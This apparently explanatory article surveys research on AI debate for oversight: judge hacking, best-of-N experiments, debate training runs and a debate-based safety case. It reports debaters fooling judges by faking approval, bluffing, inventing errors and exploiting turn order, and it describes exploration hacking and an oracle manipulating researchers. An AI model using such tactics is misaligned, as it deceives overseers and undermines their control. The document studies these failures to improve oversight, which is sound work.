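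A judge did this well on one programming problem, which asks for a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program accepted anything from *n* upwards. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, added one easy case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and tried three points with a total of 3, an input neither debater had used. The program would accept this input even though the smallest possible total for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

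In another debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed on the input 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge answered with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case. The code contained no such case, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

With only five pairings, the effects of the two conditions can't be separated, because both held in three cases and both failed in two. The size of the benefit also depends on how weak the judge is. The judge's original instructions had pushed it to invent bugs in correct programs, and when the team simplified them, the gain for the large Qwen debaters fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using a judge as large as the debaters instead cut the gain to 3.3 points, and making both changes cut it to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. The gain shrank because macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82, while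 macro-F1 after a debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. One independent critique is therefore enough for labelling answers, and for the large Qwen pairing it costs about a third as much as a full debate. The team doesn't claim the same for training, where later speeches might be useful in other ways.

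These critics had little reason to mislead anyone, because they were free to agree, their instructions said both sides could win, and no reward had shaped how they argued. After seeing the critic, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so much of their improvement came from adopting the critic's sincere opinion. Under zero-sum payoffs, a critic also gains by attacking correct answers, so its disagreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. Even these critics rejected 4% to 16% of the correct programming solutions, depending on the pairing, sometimes because they traced the code incorrectly. A judge that can't run the code may find such a trace convincing.

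Faulty answer keys can also distort these experiments. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate seemed to make judges endorse far more wrong solutions. The team traced this to faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine entries. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but the benchmark marked their solutions wrong.

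### Selection as a substitute for training

None of these results shows what happens when debaters adapt to the judge. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest, gives a rough idea. The output it keeps is more like that of a model trained on the judge's scores than a single sample is.

Researchers measure how far such a method shifts a model's outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the formula for best-of-N:

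KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.6 for N = 4, 1.4 for N = 10 and 2.0 for N = 20, so the 2024 study's best-of-4 was a mild test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compares two ways of optimizing against an imperfect reward model, best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. But the relationship between the reward model's score and true quality is similar for both methods, which is the main reason to think best-of-N can predict anything about training.

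### A tree with two solutions

In 2026, a team at Arcadia Alignment applied best-of-N to both sides of a debate. It measured proposer accuracy, because a judge whose scores are wrong in absolute terms can still be useful for training. If a judge gives right solutions a 0.4 probability of being right and wrong ones 0.1, it rates every solution as probably wrong, but selection still favours the right ones.

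In an invented example of the method, a model writes two programs for the same problem, one wrong (X) and one right (Y). A critic writes two critiques of each. The judge gives a probability that each program is right, first without a critique and then with each of its critiques.

| | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average of the critiques | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
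| Y (right) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With best-of-2, the critic draws twice at random from the two critiques, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that gives the program the lower score. It keeps the harsher critique three times out of four, so X's value is ¾ × 0.10 + ¼ × 0.80 = 0.275. The proposer then draws twice from the two programs in the same way and keeps the one with the higher value, so it gets the better-scoring program three times out of four.

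A proposer that chooses at random is right 50% of the time. If it chooses by the judge's scores without critiques, the result is judge hacking, in which its average score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 but its accuracy falls to 25%, because the judge scores X above Y. With critiques, the proposer is right 75% of the time, whether the critic is average or optimised, because Y scores higher in both cases.

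A stronger critic can also do harm. Suppose the two critiques of Y score 0.90 and 0.05, the second because the judge believes its claim about a bug that doesn't exist. Y's average is 0.475, still higher than X's. But against a best-of-2 critic, Y averages only 0.26, and the proposer goes back to choosing X three times out of four.

### What happened with larger trees

Arcadia Alignment used 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some trees, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model and costs about $500 per question. In a larger pool of S outputs, the one ranked k-th from the bottom survives best-of-n with probability

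(k/S)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/S)ⁿ

so the top one of 50 survives best-of-10 about 18% of the time. The formula lets researchers vary the pressure on each side without generating anything new.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B judged by answering "yes" or "no". The probability the judge gave to "yes" served as the score. The main results cover 28 questions that Sonnet solved only some of the time. These were programming contest problems (LiveCodeBench), ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean.

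With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the same selection made the proposer win more often but be right less often, as in the invented tree. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, where the proposer won less often and was right more often. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where it mainly helped wrong proofs win.

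Longer transcripts don't explain all of this. When the team gave the proposer as many extra tokens for thinking as a full debate uses, debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

Rebuttals helped here but not in the experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, possibly because of the critics' instructions. Arcadia's critics had to attack every solution and were not allowed to concede, so a correct solution always faced an objection that only a rebuttal could answer. The critics also had no private space to think, and they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them.

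Optimising the critic did not clearly improve results on any of the three kinds of task. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but searching for the most damaging critique added little, except perhaps on programming problems with a rebuttal round. An adversarial critic may still be useful, because the estimates get noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to make a difference.

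The results also varied by question. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and selection favoured critiques that merely sounded damaging.

One of the helpful cases is less reassuring than it looks, because the judge rejected a wrong program after accepting a critique that was also wrong about the answer. The problem concerns a random walk that starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and asks how many moves it takes on average to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample input. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique contained a miscalculation that also gave 6, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critique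 gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, made up of one move to the first end, one back, and an average of three more to reach the other end.

### What selection among samples leaves out

Best-of-N selects outputs separately for each question. If a certain confident phrase slightly raises the judge's score on all questions, selection favours it a little each time, but the effect doesn't build up from one question to the next. Weight updates add up these small advantages until the phrase appears everywhere. The Arcadia team says its method can't study such universal tricks.

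Best-of-N selection is also limited to what the model already writes. It can make a given output at most N times as likely, so an argument that the model produces once in 100,000 attempts appears at most once in 10,000 under best-of-10. Reinforcement learning makes many small updates and has no such limit, so it could make a rare deception or a rare insight common.

The two methods also use the scores differently. Best-of-N uses only their order, so it makes the same choice whether two scores are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.90 and 0.10. In a REINFORCE update, the size of the gap determines how much the weights change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can work less well in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. A debate format that does well with best-of-N might therefore still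 train a model slowly.

The opponents don't learn either, because every critique comes from the same unchanged model. The critic can't get better at exposing a new trick and the proposer can't find new ways to get past the critic, so the cycles of lying and detection that theorists worry about can't arise. Arcadia's team regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a format to work in training. It may not even be necessary, since a critic that gains nothing from choosing among its existing critiques could still learn to write better ones.

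## Training runs: what debaters learn from verdicts

Nobody appears to have trained a language-model debater on verdicts that people gave during the training. In the runs published so far, a judge model decided the debates. The 2024 run by Arnesen and colleagues came closest to human judgement, because its judge model had learned from people's verdicts on other debaters. The earliest run, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in a 2023 update from Anthropic, used a judge model that learned from the right answers. Two larger runs followed in 2026, one at Google DeepMind and one in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

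| Run | Debaters | Judge model | How the judge learned to judge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | From the right answers | Questions about a hidden story |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo | From earlier human verdicts | Questions about a hidden story |
| MATS project, 2026 | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Instructions only | Competition mathematics |
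| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Instructions only | Competition mathematics |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Instructions only | Questions about a story |

Researchers use model judges partly to save human labor. A run of 100 steps in the MATS project took 51,200 debates, which human judges would need about 8,500 hours to judge at ten minutes per debate. In a post about their run, Kenton and colleagues add that a single attempt at a long task can now be millions of tokens long. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

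Julian Michael, who worked on the 2024 study, said in a talk that year, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that models weren't very good at judging or debating, and that debate would probably need as much investment in human feedback as RLHF already gets. Carro and colleagues also doubt that fully automated training is reliable enough for high-stakes uses, given their results with weaker judge models.

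### Training the judge along with the debaters

In Anthropic's run, copies of Claude 2 argued for the two possible answers to a question. Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed because the models didn't engage with each other's points, so in this run each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The reward was the judge's log-odds for the debater's answer. If the judge gave one debater's answer a probability of 80%, that debater received ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and its opponent received −1.4.

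The judge trained at the same time on the right answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge trained the same way but never saw any arguments, and its accuracy stayed at about 67%. The first judge had therefore become better at reading arguments.

The debaters improved too, in that later versions beat earlier ones. But stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The gain in accuracy came from training the judge, which required correct answers that developers won't have for the questions debate is meant for. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on subjects with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new subject to see whether the judge still reached the right verdicts. The later runs in the table did not test this.

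### Teaching a model to prefer the better speech

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters but not the judge. They first had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, imitate debates written by people and by GPT-4. They then trained it on pairs of alternative speeches, with a reward for each speech estimated from the judge's verdicts.

Their variant of direct preference optimisation compares the model being trained, π, with a saved copy from before this stage, π_ref. The change in how likely the model is to write each speech implies a preference between speeches y₀ and y₁:

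P(y₀ over y₁) = σ( β [ log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training moves this preference towards a target of σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)). The team set β to 0.5 and γ to 7. If the judge's verdicts give one speech a reward 0.2 higher than the other, the implied preference reaches its target once training has multiplied the better speech's probability, relative to the worse one's, by e^(7 × 0.2/0.5), or about 16. Over a speech of 200 words, that takes an increase of about 1.4% per word.

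Standard direct preference optimisation uses only which speech did better, so it treats a narrow win and a clear one alike. The team also tried using the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward, as Anthropic had. Models trained with either reward beat a model trained the standard way about 70% of the time, but narrowly lost to one trained with the confidence itself.

### What made the verdicts more accurate

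After training, the debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 held-out questions, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the starting ones, a small but statistically significant gain. Neither the judge nor the debaters had trained on the right answers at this stage. A consultant trained against the same judge also became more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

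To find out why debate did better, the team compared it with three forms of consultancy. The same trained consultant produced the arguments in all three.

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose scores are averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
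| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing a case for both answers and comparing them directly. The other two points could have come from refutation, but there was little other sign that refutation mattered. Verdicts were as accurate after one-turn debates, where the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two-turn debates.

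A sample transcript suggests why. One debater argues that a family in a science fiction story is travelling together to do missionary work, and the other argues that they are travelling to make money. Each quotes a line that seems to support its answer. In the second turn, each says the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" and mostly repeats its own case, so the replies give the judge little new information.

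Having an opponent did change what the model learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the text it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The team also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

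These results support debate as a way to help a judge. But the researchers had assigned the answers, and Michael pointed out in his talk that the aim was to make the trained model, not just its supervisor, more accurate.

### Letting the proposer choose its answer

Both 2026 runs used proposer-critic debates for that aim, with the proposer choosing its own answer. The main measure was the proposer's accuracy. The MATS project took its problems from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open-weight model, was both proposer and critic.

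The team compared four ways of rewarding the proposer:

- Consultancy, in which the judge sees only the solution. Unlike the consultants in the 2024 study, this one chooses its own answer.
- A two-turn debate, with a solution and a critique.
- A four-turn debate, with a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.
- Checked answers, in which a program compares the solution's answer with the right one.

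With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge, proposer accuracy rose in all four conditions. Consultancy did worst, the two debate formats did better, and checked answers did best, as the team had predicted. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the four curves were no longer clearly separate. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

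The evidence for this ordering is weak. It comes from one random seed, and the team put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. The prompts also told the debaters to seek the truth, and nobody tested how much that instruction contributed.

### The critic that changed sides

In the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

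The critic also learned to exploit the order of turns. In its first critique, it would say that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. In its final reply, it would declare the solution wrong. The proposer had no turn left, so the judge read this claim last and saw no rebuttal.

The MATS team blamed two features of the format. The critic earns its reward by getting the solution rejected, even if the solution is right, and it always speaks last. They suggested heavily penalizing critics whose objections the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether these changes would produce a sound format or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

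The proposer kept improving even though the judge got worse, because reinforcement learning subtracts a baseline from each reward, so only differences between attempts at the same problem affect the update.

| | Chance that the judge accepts a right solution | Chance that it accepts a wrong one | Average push on a right solution | Average push on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge hacking | 90% | 40% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
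| After judge hacking | 20% | 5% | +0.075 | −0.075 |

In this invented example, the hacked judge rejects most right solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training continues in the right direction. Training is slower, though, because about a third of the time the judge would reject all eight attempts at a problem, and the proposer would learn nothing from it. If the critic became persuasive enough to get everything rejected, learning would stop.

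### Google DeepMind's run

In a run reported in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which left the debater room to improve. The judge model could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that score but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

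Alice, the proposer, wrote a solution, and Bob, the critic, replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In the main comparison condition, Alice had no critic, and the same judge evaluated her solutions directly. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the "RLAIF" in the paper's title. In a third condition, a program checked Alice's answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
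|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as the share of the gap that debate recovered:

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Training with checked answers improved on the lone proposer by 4.7 points, and debate achieved 2.1 of those points, or 45%, without using any right answers in training. That share is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences, and the figure for checked answers comes from a single run. If that figure were one point higher, the share would be about 37%, and if it were one point lower, about 57%. The team puts the probability that debate's peak is higher than the lone proposer's at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

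After the peak, the lone proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as in the Atari experiment with a frozen reward model. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there. The table therefore favours the lone proposer, since the researchers used the right answers to find the point in training when it was most accurate. Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because developers without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

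### How the judge held up

The team measured judge hacking by how well the verdicts separated right solutions from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN right ones. An invented example with 75 right and 25 wrong solutions shows why accuracy alone isn't enough.

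| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible judge | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Stricter judge | 60 of 75 | 6 of 25 | 79% | 0.51 |

Against the lone proposer, the judge's MCC declined steadily through training. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

The transcripts show that the lone Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in the voice of the judge, or of an opponent who had supposedly checked her work. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

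One of these solutions concerned a secretary's in-box. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. This was wrong because she assumed that letter 9 would arrive at once and be typed first, when it may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and summing over all the ways to choose those letters gives the correct answer, 704. Alice ended her solution with imagined approval from Bob and the judge, and the real judge ruled her reasoning sound.

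When Bob was present, he could point out an assumption like this. In one debate, the task was to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios that add up to 8. Alice worked out a lower limit for one sum, assumed that the sum could reach it, and got about 15.86. Within his 100 words, Bob objected that no three positive numbers reach that limit. The judge confirmed this with its own algebra and ruled against Alice. Her answer was close enough to the true minimum, about 15.97, to look plausible.

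Alice also learned more slowly in debate training, which used a quarter of the lone proposer's learning rate and trained her on only half of each batch. Slower learning alone could have delayed judge hacking, and the paper reports no lone proposer trained at the lower rate. Slower learning less clearly explains why debate reached a higher peak.

The team also paired each debater with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved until about 25%. After those points, neither made consistent progress. If the two had been cycling between lying and detection, as theorists worry, newer versions should have kept beating slightly older opponents. The team saw no clear sign of this, and accuracy held steady over the same period, so slow learning alone probably doesn't explain the stability.

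### Tricks that work on every problem

Judge hacking may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model with checked answers improved quickly on those but did worse on new ones. The lone proposer's ability to convince the judge carried over much better. The team attributes this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Best-of-N experiments miss tricks that exploit these shared weaknesses.

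Two other ways of helping the judge failed. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and the proposer learned to hack this judge faster than the ordinary one. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and made it fall more steeply afterwards.

In preliminary experiments, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, so the team concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from optimising the critic in its best-of-N experiments. The two results may be compatible, because a proposer that selects among ten samples has little chance to find ways around a fixed critic, but one that trains for many steps may learn which objections that critic never raises.

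### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. It could then hardly solve a problem by itself and had to rely on the debaters. The lone proposer hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as when she trained with the stronger judge and a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge.

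The result fits the idea that debate can make up for a judge's weakness, but the debaters behaved badly. Against the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Somehow the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. The team calls this tentative evidence for longer debates and admits that it had hoped for better conduct from the debaters.

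### When instructions and rewards conflict

In another experiment, the team told Alice to deceive the judge with a convincing solution whose final answer was wrong. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in the solution itself. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her peak accuracy came close to that of an Alice with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, evidently because getting the answer right was an easier way to win than hiding an error.

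In some runs, Bob's task was to make the weakened judge reach the wrong conclusion, whatever Alice had written. He invented arithmetic errors, the judge believed him, and training didn't correct this. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a normal Bob.

The team considers this a mild test because the instruction to lie was only in a prompt, and a model with a lasting habit of deception might not drop it so easily. Still, the results are consistent with the earlier finding that Bob stopped confirming right solutions despite being told to do so. In both cases, training overrode an instruction, whether to lie or to be honest, when following it lost debates.

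### Critics hack the judge unless something stops them

The stable results depended on the word limits. In preliminary experiments without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. According to the team's post, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default with current models and formats.

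Even with the limits, Bob raised many poor objections. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles won him a vote or two but rarely a majority. At 150 words he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

Bob had difficulty even though he was able to assess Alice's solutions. In a separate experiment, the team froze Alice and rewarded Bob for correctly saying whether her solutions were right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too attached to its first opinion.

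### Why the two 2026 studies differ

The MATS team reported that proposers became more accurate while judge hacking worsened, whereas Kenton and colleagues reported that debate reduces judge hacking. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since both teams saw the critic overwhelm the judge when it had few or no restrictions. In the MATS project, the critic could write up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words) per turn. The critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's two-turn debates, so speaking last isn't enough by itself to ruin the verdicts. Speaking last seems to do more damage when the critic has room for rhetoric or an earlier turn in which to lull the proposer.

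Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think the MATS team limited the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Easy problems give a critic few real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that exposes only real errors can win at most 5% of debates, and to win more it must get right solutions rejected. When a third of the solutions are wrong, as they were early in Google DeepMind's run, a critic can win far more often by finding real errors.

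The judges also differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite worked through a solution step by step before deciding, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was swayed by strong language. Within each study, the weaker judge was easier to hack. The debaters' models and the training methods differed as well, and nobody has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Word limits are the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw the same debaters hack the same judge once the limits were gone.

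### Right answers from dishonest debates

Irving and colleagues hoped that optimal play would make both debaters honest. In the 2026 runs, the proposer learned to give more right answers, but the critic learned to bluff. That is a success if only the proposer's answer matters, as Kenton and colleagues believe. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. Because developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training, Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's answers become more correct.

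There are two problems with this. First, a bluffing critic is useful only while the judge can see through most of the bluffs. Otherwise Alice learns to write solutions that are hard to discredit with false criticism, which may differ from correct solutions. Second, Alice and Bob are the same model, and about half of the updates in the two-turn debates rewarded it for making the judge doubt a solution. Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for getting around its supervisors could become generally inclined to do so, and they see preventing this as debate's main benefit. Rewarding Bob for fooling the judge raises the same worry. Neither 2026 study tested whether the critic's habits carry over to the model's ordinary answers.

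A rise in accuracy is also limited evidence that Alice is honest. Training rewarded her for final answers that the judge believed, and in mathematics a right answer is usually the easiest to defend. She can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and late in training she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The MATS team said it would have preferred to measure honesty but found it harder to define.

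The original two-answer format might produce better behaviour, since neither debater has to attack an answer it knows to be right. The MATS team avoided it at first because the debaters agreed too often, but has since begun exploring formats that compare two solutions.

### What mathematics leaves out

Each problem in the 2026 runs has one right answer, and a judge can test an objection with a calculation, as it did with Bob's point about the unreachable limit. A judge can't do this for a question of value, such as whether to interview Eve. Kenton and colleagues expect judge models to have much more trouble telling flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones on such questions. Bob's quibbles over wording rarely won a majority in mathematics, but a dispute over how to describe Eve's career gap might decide the debate.

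Researchers would also have trouble telling whether training had worked. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models, then checking the results against the answers of a more powerful model kept out of the training, in place of known correct answers. For summaries of long documents, this comparison could reveal errors the smaller judge had missed. For questions of value, it would measure how far the trained model agreed with the more powerful one.

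Michael also pointed out in his talk that in RLHF, the person who gives the verdict is often not the person the system is working for. A judge can check whether a shortlist of applicants follows an employer's written instructions, but can't see what the employer meant by them. Employers could judge the debates themselves, but they want different things, so a debater would have to identify whose values it was addressing before it could pick out the arguments that mattered. Employers may also be mistaken about what they want. Michael thought it reasonable to agree on common standards for truthfulness, and a judge model could learn those. He saw no comparable source of verdicts on what a particular person would want after reflection.

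## The argument from debate training to a safe system

A debate-trained model could be unsafe even if every verdict rewarded the right answer. Training might not produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, and the model might behave differently once people use it for real work. A developer who wants to rely on the model therefore needs an argument that covers the reward, the training and the model's behaviour in use. Safety engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the idea in 1965, and other industries followed.

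*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies the idea to a debate-trained system. Marie Buhl, Irving and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out the argument a developer might one day make and marked where evidence was missing. The argument rests on four claims: the debate game rewards correct answers, training produces the play that the game rewards, the model keeps playing that way once deployed, and its setting can tolerate the remaining errors. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues judged that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

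*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from the practice of safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to use it to justify a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which covers how developers should train the system, isolate it and keep retraining it.

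### A researcher in a sealed data centre

Buhl and colleagues consider a system somewhat more capable than people that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy, the oracle, discusses ideas and plans with the developers but can't run code. Another copy works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers send it a research question, and it uses the machines as it likes for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It then returns something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks, and the developers reset the data centre. The sketch deals mainly with the agent. The oracle needs a separate argument because it could manipulate or blackmail the researchers who talk to it.

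The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues consider the setting safe enough partly because they expect people's errors to be less systematic on questions about AI research. Their argument would therefore not cover a system that decides whether to interview Eve.

They also define honesty as giving correct answers. A model that has quite different aims but always answers correctly counts as honest.

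### Correct answers as the winning strategy

Developers need debate because they can't directly check whether most of the agent's answers are right. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, called M, that writes out every argument and counter-argument and has a person, or a model imitating one, judge every branch. If each claim rests on ten others and there are six levels, M requires a million judgements, while a debate follows one branch and requires only one. The developer must then show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

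Debate and M can give different answers when a debater wins with an obfuscated argument, because M would examine the branch that contains the flaw. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, so the system could be useless for much of its research if honest arguments in that research are often unstable.

M can be wrong even if the debaters are perfect. Its judges see only the final claim on their own branch, so a debater can use one term in two senses. Suppose the agent argues that a monitoring method is reliable because it caught every harmful program in "the test set". On one branch, the term means 100 easy programs, all of which the method caught. On another, it means 10,000 programs, a set large and varied enough to support the conclusion. Each judge accepts the claim they see, so M accepts a false conclusion. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination,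 which would expose the switch. M can also miss true conclusions that researchers know only from experience.

The judgements that go into M are another weak point, because people may share the same errors. Developers can measure these errors in mathematics, where they know the answers, but people may err differently on other subjects. If a judge model stands in for people, the developer must also show that the model isn't deliberately misrepresenting their judgements, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but they leave open whether an argument based on such tests would work for a very capable judge.

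Experiments have tested this claim more than the other three. People have judged debates on questions with known answers, and in the 2026 training runs the proposer learned to answer correctly more often. However, the sketch requires a game in which both debaters are honest under optimal play, and the critics in those runs learned to bluff. The runs don't establish whether those games reward bluffing or training had not reached optimal play.

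### Behaviour that training never sees

A verdict can only reward what a debater has said. Suppose one debater, Bob, knows an objection that would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 90%. If he tries it in one debate out of 100, then 10,000 debates give training about 100 chances to reinforce it. If he tries it in one debate out of a million, there is a 99% chance that it never comes up in those 10,000 debates. Rewards level off and the debates look reasonable, although Bob has a much better strategy. Training has then reached a local equilibrium, where no small change in strategy helps either debater. The safety case needs something close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy.

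Bob may never come across the objection. He might also avoid it on purpose, because using it would make it a habit. Such deliberate avoidance is called exploration hacking. For example, a model could keep some form of sabotage available by avoiding every counter-argument that would teach people to recognise it. The debaters' opposed payoffs don't prevent this if both are copies of that model and both withhold those arguments.

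In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out and called it a major gap in the argument. They listed several ideas for testing whether a model is passing up reward:

- Freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably had no much better strategy left to find.
- Let a weaker model that the developers trust make many attempts and keep the best. A stronger model should learn to do at least as well, so a shortfall is suspicious.
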